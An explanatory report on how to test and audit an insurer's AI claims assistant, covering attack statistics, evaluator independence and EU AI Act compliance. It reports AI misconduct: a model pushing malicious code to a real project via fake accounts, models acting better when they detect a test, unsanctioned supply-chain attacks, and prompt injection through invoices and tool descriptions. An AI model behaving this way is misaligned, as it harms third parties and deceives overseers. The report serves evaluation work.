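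That argument holds only if the concealment is perfect. Testers would eventually catch a model that reveals its hidden objective once in 10,000 tests, and how close real models come to perfect concealment is an empirical question. Seth and Sankarapu accept this, and would substantially revise their position if, over the next two or three years, evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without looking inside the model.

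Access to a model's internals helps testers. Seth and Sankarapu cite an exercise in which teams searched a model for a hidden objective, and those with tools for reading its internals did much better than a team that had no access to the data. They also cite work on linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal values. In realistic scenarios, the probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. If one answer in a thousand is deceptive, that 1% error rate still produces about ten false alarms for every real one. Both results also required access that outside testers don't normally get. Seth and Sankarapu say that these methods are too immature to close the gap alone, and that a probe can give reproducible results without measuring what matters.

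The paper's survey of governance rules is weaker than its reasoning. It covers 21 instruments, of which 17 are laws, guidelines and codes from 13 jurisdictions and four are included for comparison, such as a vetoed Californian bill. All but one, a United Nations resolution, get a colour for how far independent testers could check what the instrument presumes. Sixteen are amber, meaning partly checkable under special arrangements. Three are red because the necessary access isn't available at any scale. Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit with a questionnaire, is split between green and amber.

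These colours depend heavily on judgement. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 rows against the primary legal texts, and they say the coding is partly normative because it includes a view of what testers should be able to obtain. For example, California's SB-53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, is red, although the evidence it accepts is the developer's own reports and incident disclosures, which require access only to outputs and documents. The paper's formal definition starts from the access that the accepted evidence assumes, so it should not produce a red here. The red comes from a further inference that a report is meaningful only if the developer can rule out dangerous hidden properties. The EU AI Act's article on the riskiest general-purpose models has the same access code as SB-53 but is amber.

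Seth and Sankarapu respond, correctly, that recoding the five most debatable rows leaves their main finding intact. But that finding is only that nearly every instrument touches on at least one claim that can't be settled by examining outputs. This follows from the argument about hidden objectives, so a reader who accepts that argument doesn't need the survey. They also concede that many regulators may have deliberately asked for a well-documented process, knowing that nobody could verify the outcome.

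Their conclusion covers only high-consequence claims, such as the absence of hidden objectives or of a tendency to escape human control. Most of the insurer's questions are more ordinary. Outputs and logs will show whether a doctored invoice triggers a payment or a file leaks into the wrong session. If a director asks the assessor to state that the hosted model has no hidden objective, the assessor should refuse. The insurer can still cap payments and have employees approve unusual ones. As long as those controls hold, they limit the loss regardless of what happens inside the model.

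### How hard the testers tried

Effort affects results as much as access does. The clearest measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, often by having them attack simulated computer networks. The models in these tests are the attackers, not the target, but effort limits the results in the same way. Standard evaluations cap the computing power a model may use. AISI found that raising the cap changed the measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks that models could solve, and how fast the leading models appeared to be improving.

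In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. AISI plotted these results against the number of tokens (small units of text) the models had processed, up to 100 million. Reporting the success rate without the token budget would have left out an important part of the result.

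The insurer can judge the assessment's effort by comparing it with what a fraudster would spend. A criminal could rationally spend thousands of euros finding a fraudulent invoice that works, because it can be reused. An assessment that used fifty euros of computing and one afternoon of a tester's time provides little evidence of what that criminal could achieve.

The result also depends on the kind of effort. A fixed test set sends the same attacks every time, while an adaptive tester, whether a person or a program, uses each response to change the next attack. Extra tries alone raise the success rate, as the jailbreak with 392 answers per request showed, and an adaptive tester also learns from the failures.

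Published comparisons support this, although *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* reports them without the attempt counts needed to judge the size of the difference. According to the review, ASTRAL, a program that generates its own tests, exposed substantially more unsafe behaviour than static test suites did. In another study it covers, disguising the attack text got past widely used filters up to 100% of the time, which is the attacker's best case and not an average. A study of 100 generative AI products, also in the review, found that automation increased coverage but human oversight remained indispensable.

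A fixed set of attacks also has to suit the product. The review gives the example of a banking chatbot, for which the attack success rate can mislead if the attacks have nothing to do with banking. Similarly, the insurer's assistant may refuse every request for bomb-making instructions in a public test set and still pay a forged plumber's bill. The review suggests reporting separate rates for attacks inside and outside the product's subject. It also warns that a rate may differ between sessions, which is a reason to run the set several times.

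Fixed sets of attacks remain useful for checking that old faults have not come back. OpenAI tests its GPT-6 Astra model against jailbreaks that testers found earlier, and also has people inside and outside the company look for new ones. The insurer could similarly replay the 300 attacks automatically after every change, at almost no cost, and pay people to work on whatever is new.

### When the model recognises the test

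Current models can often tell a test from real use, which weakens the usual assumption that a system behaves the same way in both. In April 2026, AISI named this "evaluation awareness" as an important limitation of its own results. In another exercise that month, its engineers placed an AI agent in an isolated environment and tried to hide who was running it. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of a human operator and pieced together a timeline of some of the research.

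The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment* describes a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI. The researchers trained two models not to take covert actions, such as lying or secretly breaking rules. The rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and covert actions rose when the researchers removed such remarks and fell when they added them. Some of the improvement therefore came from the models behaving better when they thought they were being tested, and it is unclear how much would carry over to real use.

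Reading a model's reasoning is an incomplete check. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 showed significant rates of evaluation awareness and did not always put that awareness into words.

The best-documented case began in July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking ability. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. Mythos 5 was asked to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. When its first attempts failed, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it, but no harm resulted.

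Anthropic then restarted the model many times from one point in the transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 attacked in 83% of these replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The 83% rate comes from one moment in one difficult task, after earlier attempts had failed, and without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. It doesn't establish how often Mythos 5 would attack strangers in other situations.

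It is also unclear what the better scores of other models mean. In its October report on the incident, AISI (2026) found that newer Claude models attacked less and that their outputs more often mentioned being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether improved training or test awareness explains the change. Counting attacks can't settle this, because either one would lower the count.

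Awareness of being tested doesn't always improve a model's behaviour, which makes its effect hard to correct for. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. This belief was associated with worse conduct, whereas models in the OpenAI experiment behaved better when they believed they were being tested. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the attack rate didn't fall when the researchers rewrote the summary of the model's progress to say that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. The model therefore didn't seem to attack only because it thought nobody was real, and it often attacked after agreeing that doing so would cause harm.

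Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model says it believes it is in a simulation. That seems right, but good behaviour is weak evidence if the model remarks that it seems to be in a test. Refusals can also weaken a clean result. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four models, but two of them frequently refused to take part in the research, which left them little chance to sabotage it in those cases.

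The insurer's problem is milder, because the main risk is that an attacker deceives its assistant, not that the assistant itself schemes. Still, a model may treat an invoice more warily than it would in normal use if the customer is called Test Customer 14 and has a balance of exactly 1,000 euros. The assessor could run the same attacks in two copies of the test environment, one obviously artificial and one with plausible names and ordinary claims mixed in with the forged ones. If the forged invoices succeed more often in the realistic copy, the assessor should report that rate. Similar rates in both would be reassuring but not conclusive, since the model may have recognised both as tests.

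### One result and its set-up

AISI's December 2026 result shows how many conditions can apply to a single number. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network, without human help in every completed run. Zero Energy is better protected than The Last Ones and has no planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

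Even a perfect score of 12 out of 12 is compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%. The set-up limits the result more, because several conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the runs don't show what the models would do in public use. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the network had automated protection software but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. One Windows protection was off because it didn't work well with the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected internal services from the start, so they didn't have to break in from outside.

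Other conditions hindered the attacker or made the network unusual. This time the test ran without internet access. AISI said that bigger budgets, better supporting software or a human steering the model could all improve the results. The network was small, with no real users, no cloud services and none of the forgotten old machines found in real companies. Nobody can combine these factors to tell whether 100% is too high or too low for a given company.

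The result does support the claim that these models can carry out a long attack on a hardened network from an inside position, with nobody to stop them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the network's design, similarly said the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But it thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks unaided. AISI plans to fix the starting position and test attacks from outside and inside separately, which will produce two narrower results instead of one ambiguous one.

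### Changes that end a result's validity

The insurer's report applies to one configuration of the claims assistant, and the insurer will keep changing that configuration. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* says that red teaming has to be repeated, especially after a structural change to the product. Five kinds of change matter most here.

The company that hosts a model may replace it with a version that has the same name but behaves differently. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that about a month after Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, a newer version solved it in six of ten. That difference alone is weak evidence of a change, because two identical models given ten attempts each would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. But the newer version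 also solved a second network, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts.

A newer model is not always safer than the one it replaces. In simulations, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra attempted complete attacks on outside software projects at a higher rate than its two predecessors (*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*). The insurer should fix the exact model version in its contract if the host allows it, and otherwise ask for notice of updates.

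**New instructions.** The insurer may rewrite the assistant's instructions to make it friendlier or to repair a fault. In the same study of GPT-6 Astra, when the researchers stated more explicitly that internet access was off limits, the model took unsanctioned actions less often but didn't stop. Telling the claims assistant to ignore instructions in invoices might also only partly work, and a friendlier tone could make it more willing to believe a sad story. Gringras found that the same surrounding software can help one model and harm another, which is a further reason to test the new instructions.

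If the assistant is given a tool for sending emails after the test, a planted instruction could make it email customer data to an attacker. The test didn't cover that route because the route didn't exist yet. The tool also adds text to the model's input, including the tool's description. Sakib and colleagues found that some models were far easier to hijack through tool descriptions than through tool output.

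Raising an assistant's payment limit from 500 to 5,000 euros may not change the attack success rate, but it makes the loss from each successful attack ten times larger. If 0.5% of attacks succeed, a campaign of 500 attempts would cost the insurer 12,500 euros on average instead of 1,250. The higher limit also makes it worthwhile for fraudsters to try harder, so although the earlier count of successful attacks remains accurate, the amount of testing behind it may no longer be enough.

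If the insurer later starts accepting claims in Polish, or lets repair firms email their estimates directly, a clean result on German invoices doesn't cover the new data. For example, JailBench, a Chinese-language test set described in the review, exposed deep weaknesses that English-centred sets had missed. The data can also change without any decision by the insurer, for instance when customers start uploading screenshots instead of scanned letters.

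Some changes don't call for a full new assessment. The assessor can replay the old attacks, as after a repair, and then aim new ones at the part that changed. This works only if the first report recorded the model version, the full text of the instructions, the tools and their permissions, and the document sources precisely enough for someone to notice a difference. Small changes can add up, so the insurer also needs a date after which it retests regardless. The law has separate criteria for whether a change counts as a "substantial modification".

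A result can also become outdated without any change to the assistant, because attackers improve. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on a network that its successors broke into every time. The National Cyber Security Centre expects models with comparable hacking skills to be openly downloadable during 2027, when criminals will be able to use them without any company's safeguards or monitoring. It advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

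## What does the assessor's independence add?

The upper bound from the insurer's 300 clean attempts would be the same whether its own developers or an outside firm ran them. The formula assumes that the report covers every attempt, and someone who reads only the report has to take that on trust.

Suppose the assistant fails in 0.5% of attempts. A test of 300 attempts will then find no failures 22% of the time. If the developers run the test four times with fresh invoices and report only the best result, they will be able to report a test with no failures 63% of the time. They can do this without being dishonest, since a team under pressure to launch can easily persuade itself that the earlier runs had a faulty set-up.

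An outside firm has less reason to do this. But the insurer could hire four firms and show its customers only one report, which would have the same effect on the numbers. A customer reading a report labeled "independent" still needs to know what the insurer and the firm agreed.

### Degrees of independence

Bogen describes three degrees of independence, with blurred boundaries between them.

| Degree | Who typically does the work | What they gain | What they lose |
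|---|---|---|---|
| Low | The developer's own teams | Full access, candid colleagues, and the chance to test before launch | They may need approval to pursue a question or share the answer, and can pick tests that are likely to go well |
| Moderate | Outside firms or researchers under contract | Some access to documents, staff and unreleased products, with less at stake in the result | Hope of further work may soften their findings |
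| High | Journalists, academics and advocacy groups | Free choice of questions and wording, and the most public trust | They usually see only the public product, after its release, and struggle for funding |

The insurer's assessor is moderately independent. The contract gives the assessor a test copy of the assistant and the assistant's instructions, but it also gives the insurer some influence over the assessment. A journalist could publish anything about the assistant but would have to test it as an ordinary customer, and might not notice if the insurer had changed the model the week before.

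Insiders also differ from one another. An internal audit team can see nearly as much as the developers, but its job is to reduce the company's risk, even when that delays a product. For a routine retest, the insurer's auditors may be a better choice than an outsider who needs a week to learn how claims work.

A legal settlement can provide both access and independence. When Meta settled a case with the US Department of Justice in 2022, it agreed to have an outside reviewer verify its compliance reports. Meta could propose a reviewer who had not worked on the matter before, but the government could object and ask the court to pick someone else. The settlement also listed the information Meta had to hand over. The insurer's assessor has no court to appeal to, so the contract should list the promised access just as precisely.

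### The parts that a reader can check

Independence is easier to judge in parts, starting with who chooses the assessor. At the insurer, the manager who wants to launch the assistant shouldn't make that choice alone. New York City's law on automated hiring tools goes further and excludes auditors who helped develop or use the tool, have an employment relationship with its vendor, or have a financial interest in the company being audited.

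Who pays an assessor matters less than the terms of payment, as two audits of hiring software that Bogen compares show. HireVue, which sells automated interview assessments, hired the audit company ORCAA and required readers to accept a legal agreement before they could see the report. The report didn't state how much influence HireVue had over the wording. Its competitor pymetrics paid a university through a research grant before the researchers delivered their results. The researchers published the contract, the test plan and the budget, and pymetrics had no right to edit the findings except to protect proprietary information. Other scholars still criticised the pymetrics audit for apparent conflicts of interest, but they could read the terms for themselves.

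The client can also weaken a test by controlling its scope and time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, was promised five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, lists 20 business days or more as often necessary. SecureBio narrowed its test and then got only four days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another testing group, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

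An assessor can gain more access without giving up the right to publish. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes a system in which Anthropic assigns outside evaluators to one of three levels, each with more access and more freedom to publish than the one below. Evaluators at the lowest level, including SecureBio, conduct narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without permission. At the top level, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, has six people with company laptops, office space and access close to that of employees. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, and METR may state publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

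Formal access is less useful to an assessor if employees are afraid to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom said they believed it was for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, and a spokesperson said the three had broken rules on handling sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, the insurer can avoid the problem by telling its staff in writing what they may discuss with the assessor.

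Publication rights also include the right to report that a test happened. In a 2026 pilot, METR didn't let companies veto its industry-wide report, an improvement on earlier arrangements that had required their approval. But according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, any company could leave silently before approving the use of its non-public information, so readers of such a report can't tell whether a company dropped out after seeing something it disliked.

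Other business between an assessor and its client can create a conflict of interest even when the fee for the test is small. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside Anthropic. Accenture also has an arrangement to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict. For the insurer, the obvious worry is an assessor that also sold it the invoice filter, because a successful attack would embarrass both companies.

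### METR's assessment of Anthropic

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published on 5 November 2026, shows what an outsider can do with unusually deep access. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and did not attack any system. From 12 August to 29 October, it examined data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff.

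METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains how access affected the estimate. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times in its own document for Haiku 5.5. Using the company's index, METR calculated 1.9 because it included models that Anthropic had not released. The 95% interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, which includes Anthropic's figure, so the two estimates are compatible.

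Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions and disclose whether they depended on the missing evidence. According to METR's summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, METR also included a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In the summary, METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. Much of the missing evidence was open to several interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

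Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he called the details commercially sensitive and argued that publishing them could help other developers go faster, which would worsen the danger METR was worried about. That is a reasonable defence, but it doesn't help a reader test the conclusion. In Seth and Sankarapu's terms, the claim is fragile because no other independent party can repeat the check.

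To rely on the study, the public therefore has to trust METR instead of Anthropic. This is an improvement, since METR runs on donations and takes no payment from AI companies for its work. But the companies do give it access to their models and free computing power, and METR has disclosed that these create an incentive to keep "a cordial relationship" with them.

METR has still criticised Anthropic in public. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the company's February risk report and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a staff survey whose size, questions and framing made it weak evidence. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, in November METR compared the public and private versions of the next report and concluded that the public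 one "overall understates" the acceleration. An evaluator too anxious to keep its access would hardly have published either review, though two critical reviews don't show that METR never softens a finding.

### Competence and accreditation

An independent assessor can still be bad at the job. The insurer's outside accountants have no stake in the claims assistant, but they may never have planted an instruction in an invoice. Conversely, the engineer who built the payment filter may be the person best able to bypass it.

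The best evidence that outsiders find things insiders missed comes from two exercises listed in METR's *Updates*. In one, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. In the other, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks on OpenAI's equivalent. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities. Neither included a comparison with insiders given the same three weeks, so some of the benefit may have come from the additional work rather than the outsiders' fresh view.

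Accreditation is formal recognition, by a body set up for the purpose, that a laboratory or inspection body is competent to do particular kinds of work. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, sets requirements for competence, impartiality and consistent operation. Accreditation covers only a listed set of activities, so the insurer should ask to see the list. For example, accreditation for testing electrical appliances does not cover adversarial testing of chatbots.

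An accredited assessor isn't necessarily a separate company. The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies, distinguishes third-party bodies from those that belong to the organisation whose products they inspect, and both kinds can be accredited. An accredited in-house team may be more careful than an unaccredited outsider, but it isn't independent of the insurer's management.

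Avani Desai (2026), who runs the cybersecurity assessment firm Schellman, argues in *Schellman CEO* that neither a background in model testing nor one in assurance automatically qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. Testers understand how models behave and how attackers think, while assurance professionals know how to examine controls and evidence. The insurer may need both, for example a tester to forge the invoices and an auditor to check that employees really review the payments the system flags.

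### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised four layers of oversight. Each company would monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, and an internal team would check that the monitoring works. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" would assess the same controls, and a committee of independent board members would receive the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems.

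No one has identified any legal force in the accord, and it came with no penalty for violations. Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method. It names no existing standard for the auditors to apply, and the companies are to work out standards among themselves at regular meetings. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* adds that the federal task force Trump set up days later has no stated role in enforcing the accord.

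The dates came out of a meeting between the companies and the task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives the timetable. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to have the board committee hold a first compliance review by then. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

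On this timetable, a company could hire its auditor a month before it has the internal standards the auditor is supposed to check. The auditor's task is also narrow. Controls can operate as the company intended and still be too weak to stop an attacker. A favourable audit under the accord would therefore give the insurer some evidence about the company that hosts its model, but none about whether a doctored invoice gets past the insurer's own filter.

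### Objections to relying on outsiders

Trump justified leaving oversight to the companies by saying they have the most to lose. "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake," he told reporters (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). If that incentive is enough, paying an outside assessor adds cost and delay for little benefit.

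A company's own testing is most trustworthy for harms that the company itself suffers. The insurer loses money on every forged invoice, so it has good reason to want the truth about payments from its own team. When the assistant discloses a customer's file, the customer suffers first, and the insurer may never find out. Outside testing therefore adds more for privacy than for payments. Even a company with a lot to lose may not listen to its own staff. Bogen cites research showing that companies often fail to act on bad results from internal evaluations.

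Desai objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could both keep the promise with assessments of very different quality. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so rules on qualifications and accreditation would probably bring it business, but anyone can confirm the gap by reading the accord. How strict the rules should be is an open question. Demanding the credentials of a large audit firm could exclude the small nonprofits that have done much of the best technical work, and Desai concedes that smaller developers need an assurance process they can afford.

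Others doubt that voluntary arrangements can work at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only legal mandates would change this. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem is money, because evaluators need some way to support themselves. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station inspectors inside the largest banks. But banks can't dismiss their inspectors, while no law requires Anthropic to keep METR.

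Even if a law required an outside test and a minimum number of days, somebody would still have to find enough skilled testers, and a handful of small groups now do this work. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the White House task force, has suggested a middle course in which auditors report to company boards while the government can verify compliance and pursue enforcement. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* presents this as an idea under discussion, and the December timetable didn't include it.

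### What an outsider can't change

An outside assessor can make a result more believable, try attacks that the insurer's staff wouldn't have thought of, and report findings they might have kept quiet. Independence doesn't make the sample larger, though. If the insurer pays for 50 independent attempts and all of them fail, the upper bound on the attack success rate is 5.8%. Its own developers could run 3,000 attempts overnight and, if none succeeded, get a bound of 0.1%. Their test would be harder to trust but would give more information about rare failures of the system.

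The insurer can combine its developers' testing with the assessor's independent check. The developers run the 3,000 attempts and keep every log, and the assessor rescores 300 logs picked at random. If the developers had wrongly marked 30 successful attacks as failures, the assessor's sample would include at least one of them about 96% of the time. Rescoring wouldn't expose attempts that the developers never logged, so the assessor should also have the test environment record each attempt automatically, somewhere the developers can't edit.

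Independence doesn't widen the scope either, because an assessor who is free to report any finding can still test only what the contract allows. It also gives the assessor no power over what happens next. METR can publish that a risk report is inadequate, but neither METR nor the insurer's assessor can stop the company from going ahead.

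## Can a test show that a system complies with the law?

A test alone can't show that a system complies with the law. To reach a legal conclusion, someone has to find the rule that applies, establish the facts, and decide whether the facts satisfy the rule. An adversarial test contributes only facts. When the insurer's assessor reports that a doctored invoice triggered a payment in six of twenty attempts, the insurer's lawyers still have to work out which laws cover a claims assistant and whether any of them forbids that failure.

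A test can reveal an obvious breach of the law, such as a breach of data protection law when any customer can read any other customer's file just by asking for it. A clean result is seldom as useful for judging compliance, because a law may require things that no attack can reveal, such as a written procedure or a record of where the training data came from. The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, contains many such requirements.

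### The same system under different rules

The Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that EU product law already requires an outside assessor to check, such as many medical devices. Others are high-risk because their intended use appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes hiring, credit scoring and border control. Point 5(c) covers "risk assessment and pricing in relation to natural persons" in life and health insurance. Burning Cost's *EU AI Act insurance pricing* (2026), a blog post for insurers, quotes the provision in full and notes that it omits motor and property insurance. No other entry in Annex III covers the insurer's home-insurance claims assistant, so it isn't high-risk.

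Use in health insurance doesn't by itself bring a system under point 5(c). The European Commission's examples exclude systems that handle health-insurance claims, even if they check whether a claim is valid or calculate the amount to pay, because handling a claim is a different activity from assessing a risk or setting a price. They include a system that predicts a group's yearly medical costs when the prediction becomes the premium. The insurer could therefore move its assistant from claims for burst pipes to claims for hospital bills without bringing it under 5(c).

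Suppose the insurer instead uses the part of the assistant that reads uploaded documents, unchanged, to read applicants' medical letters and set the price of their health cover. It is still true that none of the assessor's 300 attempts to manipulate the assistant with instructions planted in documents succeeded, and the upper bound on the success rate is still about 1%. But the system is now high-risk. Whether invoices resemble medical letters closely enough for the old result to be useful is a separate, technical question.

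The classification depends on the "intended purpose", which the Act defines as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. An assessor can't discover this by attacking the system. The insurer is the provider of the assistant, even though it rents the model. If the insurer had instead bought the assistant from a software company that sold it for home claims, switching it to health pricing would make the insurer the provider, with all of a provider's duties. The software company would normally have to help with documents and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, contains these provisions in their current form.

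Another exception applies to listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. The provider makes that judgement, documents it and registers the system in an EU database. The exception doesn't cover systems that profile people, meaning they automatically evaluate personal aspects such as health. A tool that prices insurance cover from someone's medical letters almost certainly profiles people.

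The Commission had until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on these classifications and published a draft in May. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledge that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Hadjistyllis (2026) therefore overstated their force in *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems*, a summary for Europe's actuaries, by expecting them to decide whether life and health pricing models fall within the Act. An insurer with an unusual pricing tool may be unsure of the tool's legal status for years, however thoroughly it tests the tool.

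Whether the Act's high-risk rules apply also depends on when a system enters service. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of those rules would have begun to apply. It postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. A system already in service before its date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the insurer launches its health-pricing tool in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change the design, the high-risk requirements won't apply to it. They will apply to an identical tool that a competitor launches in January 2028, even though an assessor could attack both tools and get identical results.

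A system outside the high-risk class is still subject to the law. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) stresses that the delay doesn't apply to duties elsewhere in the Act, such as telling people they are dealing with an AI system. Data protection law also applies as before, so if the claims assistant shows customer B's file to customer A, the insurer has a legal problem whether or not Annex III covers the assistant.

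### What a test can show about each requirement

If the health-pricing tool goes into service in 2028, Articles 9 to 15 will set requirements for the system, and Article 17 will require the insurer to run a quality management system.

| Article | Main requirement | What an adversarial test can show | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | A continuous process for finding and reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Risks that the provider missed, and whether a safeguard holds against the attacks tried | Whether the process runs for the system's whole life, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
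| 10, data | Relevant, sufficiently representative data, with as few errors as possible | At most a symptom, such as odd prices for one group | Where the data came from, and how the provider looked for gaps and bias |
| 11, technical documentation | Up-to-date documents, finished before launch, that demonstrate compliance | A mismatch between the documents and the running system | Whether the documents cover everything the Act lists |
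| 12, records | Automatic logs of relevant events | Whether the assessor's attacks appear in the logs | Whether the logs record the right events |
| 13, information for users | Instructions that state the purpose, the tested performance and the known limits | A weakness that the instructions omit | Whether the instructions are clear and complete |
| 14, human oversight | People who can understand, override and stop the system | Whether reviewers notice a manipulated price, and whether the stop function works | Whether the design guards against people trusting the system too much |
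| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | An appropriate level of each throughout the system's life | Successful attacks, and an upper bound after a clean result | Whether the level is appropriate |
| 17, quality management | Written policies, procedures and responsibilities | Very little | A review of the policies and of how staff follow them |

A clean result helps mainly with Article 15. For most of the other articles, an assessor is more likely to contradict the provider's evidence than to replace it. The documents might state that an employee approves every premium above a certain amount, while the assessor's log contains one issued without approval. The insurer would then have evidence of problems under Articles 11 and 14, even though the assessor was testing only whether planted text could change a price.

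### Testing under Article 9

The Act requires providers to test high-risk systems, but it doesn't require an outsider to run the tests, and its testing rules don't mention attackers. Under Article 9(6), the tests should help the provider choose the right measures against risk and ensure that the system performs consistently and complies with the requirements. Article 9(7) allows testing under real-world conditions. Article 9(8) requires testing before launch at the latest, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has set in advance and that suit the system's intended purpose.

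Read literally, Article 9(6) requires testing to ensure compliance, which conflicts with the claim that a test contributes only facts. The European Commission's summary of *Article 9*, which has no legal force, also describes testing as required to ensure compliance and performance. But a test can't ensure that the training data are representative or that the instructions are clear, and both are required. A more workable reading is that the provider must test whatever it can and must not launch a system that misses its thresholds. Article 43 then requires the provider or a notified body to judge compliance as a whole, which would be pointless if passing the tests had already settled it.

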